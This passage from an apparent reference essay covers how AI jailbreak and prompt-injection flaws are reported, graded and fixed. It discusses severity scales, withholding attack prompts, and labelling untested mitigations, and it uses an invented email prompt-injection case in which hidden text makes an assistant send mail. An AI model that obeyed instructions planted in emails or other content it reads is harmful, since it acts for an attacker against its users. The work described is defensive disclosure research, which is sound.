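Two proposals would centralise the handling of jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify affected developers and governments under a limited embargo, and help developers share mitigations. It could build on CERT/CC, which already receives AI reports through a tool called FLARE-AI. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), would put two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security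 Agency, in charge. They would reproduce each attack and variants of it, test these on models from across the industry, and authorise publication.

Testing variants on many models would produce much better evidence than most vendors publish now. Giving the same government bodies control over publication is riskier, because they might keep a flaw secret for reasons unrelated to users' safety. An independent clearinghouse would avoid that conflict. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect participating developers to fund its bounties, so the clearinghouse would need some protection from the developers' influence.

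Developers who receive a shared mitigation should also treat it as untested on their own models, because a defence that did well for one developer could fail for another. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, adapted attacks beat Spotlighting far more often on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on GPT-5 Mini. A clearinghouse could help by passing on the details of the original test with each mitigation.

### A public advisory

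Users of AI products need advisories for the same reasons as users of other software. They may want to change a setting, look for signs of past attacks, or stop trusting a feature for a while. But Cattell and colleagues found that CVE entries for hosted services were rare, and that the CVE system had few precedents for flaws in models. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, the coordinator published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

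Microsoft's 2025 CVE entry for the prompt injection that arrived by email shows that vendors can use CVE for a hosted AI product. CVE fits less well when a model produces harmful text without any breach of data or systems, because its definition of a vulnerability requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues propose a separate catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures, for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope.

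Advisories also need a way to describe severity. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

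- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. A score of zero here makes the whole finding CJS-0.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The score depends on the circumstances as well as the jailbreak. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw. This would have been serious in early December 2021, but every scanner can now detect the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. Publication also raises the score, because a technique gets 0 for discoverability when a trusted finder keeps it confidential and the full score when it is public. A vendor could therefore correctly say that a finder had raised a jailbreak's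 severity by publishing it.

The CJS total is a minimum. Assessors may raise the level for several reasons, including the lack of a near-term mitigation. This partly restores what CVSS lost when it dropped Remediation Level, but it has a similar weakness because the draft sets no test for mitigations. If an untested fix counted, a vendor could avoid a higher rating by announcing one.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This is reasonable in an emergency, but the mitigations will probably have had little testing. Readers of a CJS level published at that point would learn how severe the jailbreak was, but not whether those mitigations worked.

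Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join the work. Anthropic still calls it an early draft. It covers only cyber jailbreaks, and there is no equivalent yet for prompt injection or for help with biological weapons.

### Checking a fix without publishing the attack

Anyone who wants to verify a fix needs the attack, or something close to it. With conventional software, finders often publish the details once a patch is out, which lets other people check the patch. Publishing is harder to justify for a jailbreak, because the details could help attackers find a variant that still works or use the attack on another vendor's model. But if the finder and the vendor keep everything secret, the public has to take their word that the fix works.

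The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, produced by an AI benchmarking consortium, deals with a similar conflict. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* divides its material into two groups:

| Published | Available only to authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
|---|---|
| Overall grades for each system | Exact attack prompts and reusable templates |
| Results for each type of attack and harm, pooled across systems | Code and procedures that turn an ordinary prompt into an attack |
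| Scoring rules and the measured error rate of the automated judge | Each system's full responses and scoring records |

MLCommons treats every publication as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm from a release rather than the typical harm. It keeps the restricted evidence so that reviewers can check its claims. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

MLCommons also decided, at a member's suggestion, to publish each system's results by type of harm only with margins of error. Version 1.0 can't provide adequate margins, partly because its automated judge makes too many mistakes, so it omits these results. The same rule would work well for fixes. A vendor that couldn't give the number of trials and its judge's error rate would not claim that a fix "blocks" an attack.

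The benchmark's rules would suit an individual flaw if they also gave the vendor the exact attack. MLCommons tells developers in general terms how their model failed, but withholds the test prompts so that nobody can train a model to pass. A vendor with a live flaw can't confirm the report or run even a level 1 test without the exact attack.

A finder could share some attacks with the company and hold back others to test the fix. In the email example, the finder wrote 100 rewordings of the hidden instruction. They could send the company the original and 60 rewordings, and give the other 40 to a coordinator, who runs them when the company announces a fix. If 11% of rewordings still get through, the coordinator has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one get through (1 − 0.89⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99). The company gets enough material to work with, and the result counts as level 2 evidence because nobody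 used the 40 to design the fix.

The coordinator could then publish how many of the 40 succeeded without publishing any of them. These counts would give an attacker little beyond confirmation that a weakness remained. CAISI and Anthropic could have released the number of trials and successes from CAISI's test of the Fable 5 safeguards while keeping the prompts private, so secrecy about the Amazon technique doesn't fully explain why the public has no figures from that test.

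This arrangement is harder to use with hosted products. All eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark are open-weight, so a tester can run them on private machines and keep the prompts secret. But a coordinator who sends 40 secret prompts to a hosted assistant reveals them to the vendor, which could find them in its logs and train on them. The vendor would have to promise not to use the prompts this way, or the coordinator would need new variants for every retest.

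Someone also has to decide who counts as a trusted reviewer. MLCommons can use its member organisations, but a lone finder has no such network and may have nowhere secure to store a dangerous prompt. A clearinghouse could hold the material and run the retests, though it would need staff who could write new variants as well as rerun the old ones.

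## How should a report label a fix that has not been tested?

The result of testing a fix, or a note that nobody has tested it, helps readers only if it appears next to the advice. Many AI flaw reports begin as online forms, which usually have plenty of room for evidence about the attack but little or none for evidence about the fix.

### What flaw-report forms collect

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including forms from AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, they also built an open-source form, called FLARE-AI. Someone who finds a flaw fills it in once and can then send the report to every organisation it concerns. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the form's release on 1 July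 as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

FLARE-AI has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, evidence files and whether the flaw is already public. The paper's technical description of the report lists no field for a suggested fix or for a test of one.

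The paper's example report describes an attack that copied part of OpenAI's language models. It lists the severity of the flaw and the error in the copied weights but has no entry for a fix, though the printed version abbreviates one part, the raw report. Although the example is dated September 2025, the attack appears to be the one by Carlini and colleagues described earlier, which OpenAI fixed before the researchers published it in 2024. The example is only an illustration, but a developer who received a real report like it would not learn that a fix existed or how well it worked.

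For the survey, Longpre and colleagues sorted the information on the forms into 29 categories. One covers steps "taken or recommended" to reduce, remediate or manage the risk, which would include both a measure that a vendor has deployed and an idea that a finder hasn't tried. No category covers tests of those steps, and the one for supporting evidence concerns only proof that the flaw exists. The survey therefore can't show whether any of the 12 forms has a question about testing a fix.

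Longer forms don't necessarily solve this. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, the most in the survey. ATLAS is meant to improve understanding of defences as well as attacks, but the survey has only one category for both kinds of step. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) form has 13 to 19 fields. FLARE-AI can convert its reports into AVID records, but the scores it passes on, for severity, prevalence and reproducibility, all describe the flaw.

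An earlier proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025), set a higher standard for evidence about the attack. It summarises a standard report that Longpre and Appel designed with 32 other authors. The report includes the system, the time, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the policies it violates, and tags to help vendors decide what to mitigate first. When the flaw concerns a model's outputs, they recommend statistics on how often the bad outputs appear. Their summary mentions no field for a fix, but the same statistics would suit one well. A finder would only need to report them both with and without the fix.

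Bounties can make the imbalance worse. In March, OpenAI opened a public bounty for AI safety problems that accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). The invented email attack, at 40%, would not qualify. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories if the finder identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $7,500 for serious, reproducible flaws when the report includes clear recommended steps or mitigations. The announcement sets a success rate for the attack but doesn't require a test of the remedy, so finders have a financial reason to include a remedy they haven't tried.

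### Labels on patches written by models

Better precedents come from companies whose models find flaws in other people's software. The models can also write patches, which maintainers have to decide how far to trust. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* reports that by 22 May 2026 the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for only 97. Anthropic concludes that the slow part is now checking, sorting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

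Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally reviews and confirms a flaw before the maintainer receives the report, and Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI discovery. If its tools produce a candidate patch, Anthropic includes it "labeled by provenance" and offers to work with the maintainer on a production-quality fix.

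The words "candidate" and "production-quality" make it fairly clear that the patch isn't finished. But a provenance label shows only where the patch came from. The policy doesn't mention testing the patch, and the human review it describes covers the finding. A maintainer could easily assume that the reviewer had also checked the patch.

The label will matter more from 1 January 2027, when Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines take effect. For the most serious flaws, the default deadline will fall from 90 days to 30, with a possible 14-day extension, so maintainers will have less time to test a candidate patch themselves.

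OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not mention candidate patches, so it has no rule for labelling one if OpenAI attaches it to a report. Reports under the policy typically include the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the flaw. A security engineer reviews each report for accuracy, reproducibility and quality before release.

A patch needs its own label, as an experiment by the security company 1Password shows. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* describes 6,480 attempts by language models to patch software flaws. The patches often left a route open to attackers or changed how the application behaved. 1Password calls a generated patch "a candidate, not proof that the vulnerability is fixed", which would be a good label for any untested fix.

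The closest precedent for a full label is *patch*, a set of AI agent instructions in a public Anthropic code repository. It turns a list of security findings into candidate patches for a person to review and never applies them itself. It has two modes and records which one produced each patch.

In static mode, one agent reads the source code and writes a patch. A second agent reviews the patch without seeing the first agent's reasoning or the original description of the flaw, and accepts or rejects it. Neither agent runs anything. Every patch from this mode gets the status "static_review_only", even if the reviewer accepted it, and the output file begins with a warning that the patches were "NOT compiled, run, or re-attacked".

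In the other mode, a program builds the patched software, repeats the original attack, checks that the software still works, and attacks it again. The status is then "ladder_passed" or "ladder_failed". According to the accompanying note, a pass shows that the crash is gone, but the patch may still cause new problems.

The most useful idea is to record the kind of check separately from the reviewer's opinion. An agent's approval of a patch after reading it is an opinion, and *patch* records it in a separate field. According to the instructions, people who build other software on the results should rely on the kind of check.

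The scheme has two weaknesses. The field that holds the status is called "verified", so a carelessly written program might treat any entry in it, including "static_review_only", as confirmation that the fix works. And "ladder_passed" doesn't show how hard the second attack was, so a patch that survived one quick attempt would get the same status as one that survived a week of attempts.

### A label for suggested fixes

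The label below is this reference's own synthesis, not an industry standard. Its separate record of testing comes from *patch*, and the idea of statistics comes from Longpre and Appel. Added fields cover problems that appeared in earlier cases. The table shows the label filled in twice for the invented email assistant, first on the day the finder reports the attack and again after the tests on a copy of the assistant.

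| Field | Before testing (3 March 2026) | After testing (12 May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to ignore commands found in emails | The same |
| Part of the attack it addresses | The assistant's decision to follow the hidden instruction. Hidden text can still reach the assistant, and the assistant can still send mail | The same |
| Evidence level | 0, untested | 1, blocks the reported attack. Failed the test for level 2 |
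| Tester | Nobody | The finder |
| System and version | None. The finder tested only the attack, on the live product | A copy built on the same model, with invented emails. Nobody has tested the live product |
| Results | None for the fix. Without it, the attack succeeded in 40 of 100 trials | Reported attack: 8 of 20 without the line, 0 of 20 with it (95% upper bound 13.9%). Rewordings with the line: 11 of 100 succeeded |
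| Known side effects | Not tested. The assistant may refuse emailed requests that users want it to carry out | Completed 88 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 96 without the line |
| Safer alternative | Switch off the assistant's permission to send mail | The same. Keep it off even if you add the line |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | 12 May 2026 |
| Who will update this label | The finder, on this page | The finder, until the company deploys a fix. After that, the company |

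The second field is there because a measure can work perfectly and still leave most of an attack intact. The email attack has three stages: the hidden text reaches the assistant, the assistant obeys it, and the mail goes out. The warning line acts on the second stage and the sending permission on the third, so a company can see that neither replaces the other and that it could use both.

The finder should never leave the "Known side effects" field blank. Readers may take an empty field to mean that the fix has no side effects, when the finder hasn't looked for any. Writing "Not tested" avoids this confusion.

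If several people test a fix, the label should list their results separately. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws found by Claude similarly keeps Claude's severity ratings separate from those of the outside security firm and the project's maintainer. A single combined figure for a fix could hide that the vendor's test went well while everybody else's went badly.

If there is room, the report should give the safer alternative its own evidence level, because in this example switching off the permission to send mail is as untested as the warning line.

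A report can label an untested fix in two sentences, without writing out all ten fields. The shortest acceptable label gives the measure, the words "not tested", the date and any safer alternative: "We suggest adding a warning to the system prompt, but had not tested this by 3 March 2026. Until someone tests it, switch off the assistant's permission to send mail."

### Weak and better wording

A report should say that a fix is untested in the same sentence that recommends it. Most readers will see the advice before they see a table, and some will see the advice only as a quotation. Wording such as "we suggest, but have not tested" makes it hard for a reporter to leave out the caveat by accident.

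| Weak wording | Better wording | Problem with the weak version |
|---|---|---|
| "This prevents the attack." | "We suggest this, but have not tested it." | Claims a result that nobody measured |
| "Recommended mitigation: add a warning line." | "Untested suggestion: add a warning line." | Readers may assume that a recommendation has been tested |
| "Adding a warning line should help." | "We expect a warning line to help, because it tells the model to ignore commands in emails. We have not tested this." | "Should" could describe a guess or a cautious reading of good data |
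| "The company has validated our report." | "The company reproduced the attack. We don't know whether it has tested the fix." | Combines two separate checks |
| "The fix blocks the attack." | "With the fix, the original email failed in 20 of 20 trials on our copy of the assistant. Eleven of 100 rewordings succeeded." | Leaves out the trials, the system and the variants |
| "The flaw has been patched." | "The company changed the product on 12 May. We have not retested it." | Reports a change as though it were a result |

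Words such as "may", "could" and "should" are poor substitutes for a label, because researchers use them to describe both tested and untested measures.

The better wordings would also suit the papers discussed at the beginning. Wang and colleagues, who attacked filters for toxic prompts, could have opened their section on defences by saying "We have not retrained a filter or model on our attacks, so we don't know how much these measures would help." Brave could have put one sentence above its four suggestions for AI browsers saying that it had tested Perplexity's fix but not the suggestions.

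The same care applies to the word "patched" in official records. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* uses "patched upstream" to mean that a patch has landed in the project after Anthropic sent its report. This definition works for counting patches, but a flaw can meet it without anyone having retested the flaw.

### Revising or withdrawing a label

A label describes the evidence on a particular date, and somebody has to change it when the evidence changes. There are four main cases:

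- **Someone confirms the fix.** Raise the evidence level and add the tester, the system, the number of trials and the date.
- **A variant gets through.** Keep the results for the original attack, add the failure, and tell readers whether to go back to the safer alternative.
- **The original attack works again.** Mark the fix as failed and withdraw the advice.
- **The product or model changes.** Mark the old results as out of date until somebody repeats the tests.

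In the second and third cases, the correction belongs next to the advice, at the top of the page, with a date, unlike Brave's correction about Comet. The finder should also write to anyone who received the advice privately, since they have no reason to check the page again.

The old entry should stay visible in all four cases. Apache did this when it moved its failed Log4j setting under a heading for discredited measures. Anthropic's dashboard has more detailed rules for findings, which would also work well for fixes. Anthropic never removes a revealed finding's identifier, project or dates from the public record. It may mark the finding as withdrawn, with the date and, where recorded, the reason. If Anthropic publishes the wrong advisory number, it strikes the number out but leaves it readable. If an outside firm revises its severity rating, the new rating appears beside the original.

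Anthropic also explains changes in its totals. Three totals were lower in November 2026 than in October because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn others. Without that note, readers comparing the two months would have had to guess the reason. A report should likewise explain why a label drops from level 2 to "failed".

The dashboard also shows why a label should name the person who will update it. The security company VulnCheck complained that nearly three weeks after launch, the dashboard still showed the same 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories in its announcement. Anthropic has since updated the dashboard several times, but during those weeks an outsider couldn't tell whether nothing had changed or nobody had entered the changes. A label could prevent this by giving the dates of the last check and the next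 planned one.

Sometimes a researcher should withdraw a label but can't yet explain why, as when Radware had found, but not yet published, a way around OpenAI's protections against ShadowLeak. "OpenAI has fixed the flaw" becomes misleading once someone finds a bypass. If the report had instead said "our original attack failed in 50 of 50 trials on 3 September" (an invented figure), that would still be true, and the researcher could leave it in place until the embargo ended and then add the bypass.

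### Fitting the label into existing formats

A finder can already use the label in a blog post or paper. These will often be the only public places for it, since OpenAI, for example, generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers.

In a CSAF advisory, the measure and the evidence level can go at the start of the remediation's free-text description. The optional date field can hold the date of the advice, and the optional web address can point to the full label. The document's revision history can record changes to the label. An untested suggestion from a finder belongs under "mitigation" or "workaround". A vendor with only level 1 evidence for a "vendor fix" should say so in the advisory, because the category otherwise implies a complete fix.

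A future version of CSAF could add an optional field for the evidence level, so that software can read it too. The default could be "not stated", because thousands of existing advisories lack this information and a default of "untested" would mislabel many fixes that vendors tested without describing the tests.

FLARE-AI would be easier to change. Its code is open, and Longpre and colleagues designed it so that others can update each reporting step separately. It already hides questions that don't apply, so most finders would see only one new question: "Are you suggesting a fix?" Anyone who answered yes would see "Has anyone tested it?", with the options "yes", "no" and "don't know". Only a "yes" would open the fields for the tester, system, results and side effects. Until the form is changed, finders can put the short version of the label in the description, which is a required field.

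The system and version field is especially important in FLARE-AI, which can send one report to many developers. If a report gives only "level 2", a developer might mistake a result from another company's model for a result from its own.

A label can also disappear when software converts a report from one format to another. FLARE-AI's conversion tools adapt reports to each recipient, and some recipients want only some of the fields. The *patch* instructions map "fix", "remediation" and "mitigation" in an incoming report to a single field, "recommendation". This makes it easier to collect advice from many sources, but it removes the distinction between a deployed fix and a suggestion. Putting "untested" in the text of the measure itself is clumsy, but it is the best protection against losing the label.

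### The burden on finders

Longpre and colleagues found that existing reporting forms have between 4 and 20 required fields, and a finder whose attack works on several companies' models may have to complete several forms. Security researchers told them that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI has a small set of required fields and a longer optional section.

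The label can follow the same rule. A finder who suggests no fix writes nothing, and one who suggests an untested fix writes one or two sentences. Only someone who has run a test needs the longer version, and they already have most of the information. Academic researchers warned Longpre and colleagues about fields that assume knowledge a reporter can't have, such as the cause of a flaw in a closed system. For the same reason, finders must be able to answer "don't know" to any question about the vendor's tests.

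Leaving out the label passes work to the vendor, which has to find out whether anyone has tried the fix before deciding what to do. The finder could tell the vendor in a few seconds. Simon Willison, a software developer, complained in 2025 about much the same behaviour in programmers who submit large, untested changes written with AI and expect code review to deal with them.

Finders might also worry that a label exposes them to blame. If a company follows advice marked "untested" and loses data, it could ask why the finder published it. A bounty reviewer might pay less for a suggestion if the finder admits to not having tried it. The finder may feel that admitting the fix is untested makes the whole report look careless.

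These worries are reasonable, but an unlabelled fix is probably riskier for the finder, because one successful attack can disprove a claim like "this prevents the attack". Writing "we have not tested this" gives the company fair warning. Whether that warning would reduce legal liability depends on the country and the facts, so finders shouldn't treat it as a blanket disclaimer.

The wording can reduce the risk a little further. FLARE-AI renamed its "policy violations" field "potential policy violations" because reviewers thought the original name implied that the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. Similarly, the label should describe the fix and not the person. "Not tested" is better than "the finder failed to test this", which would be an accusation, and often an unfair one when only the vendor can run the test. For the same reason, the tester field could hold a role, such as "independent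 researcher", when the finder wants to stay anonymous. Only 3 of the 12 systems in the survey allow anonymous reports.

Vendors and bounty programmes can remove most of the remaining pressure to leave off the label by paying the same for an untested suggestion whether or not it is labelled, and by adding a bonus for test results, including results that show the suggestion doesn't work. Under the present terms of OpenAI's bounty, a finder who tests a proposed fix and finds that it fails has one less remediation step to offer. But that finder has saved the company from deploying the fix, which should be worth at least as much as an untested suggestion.
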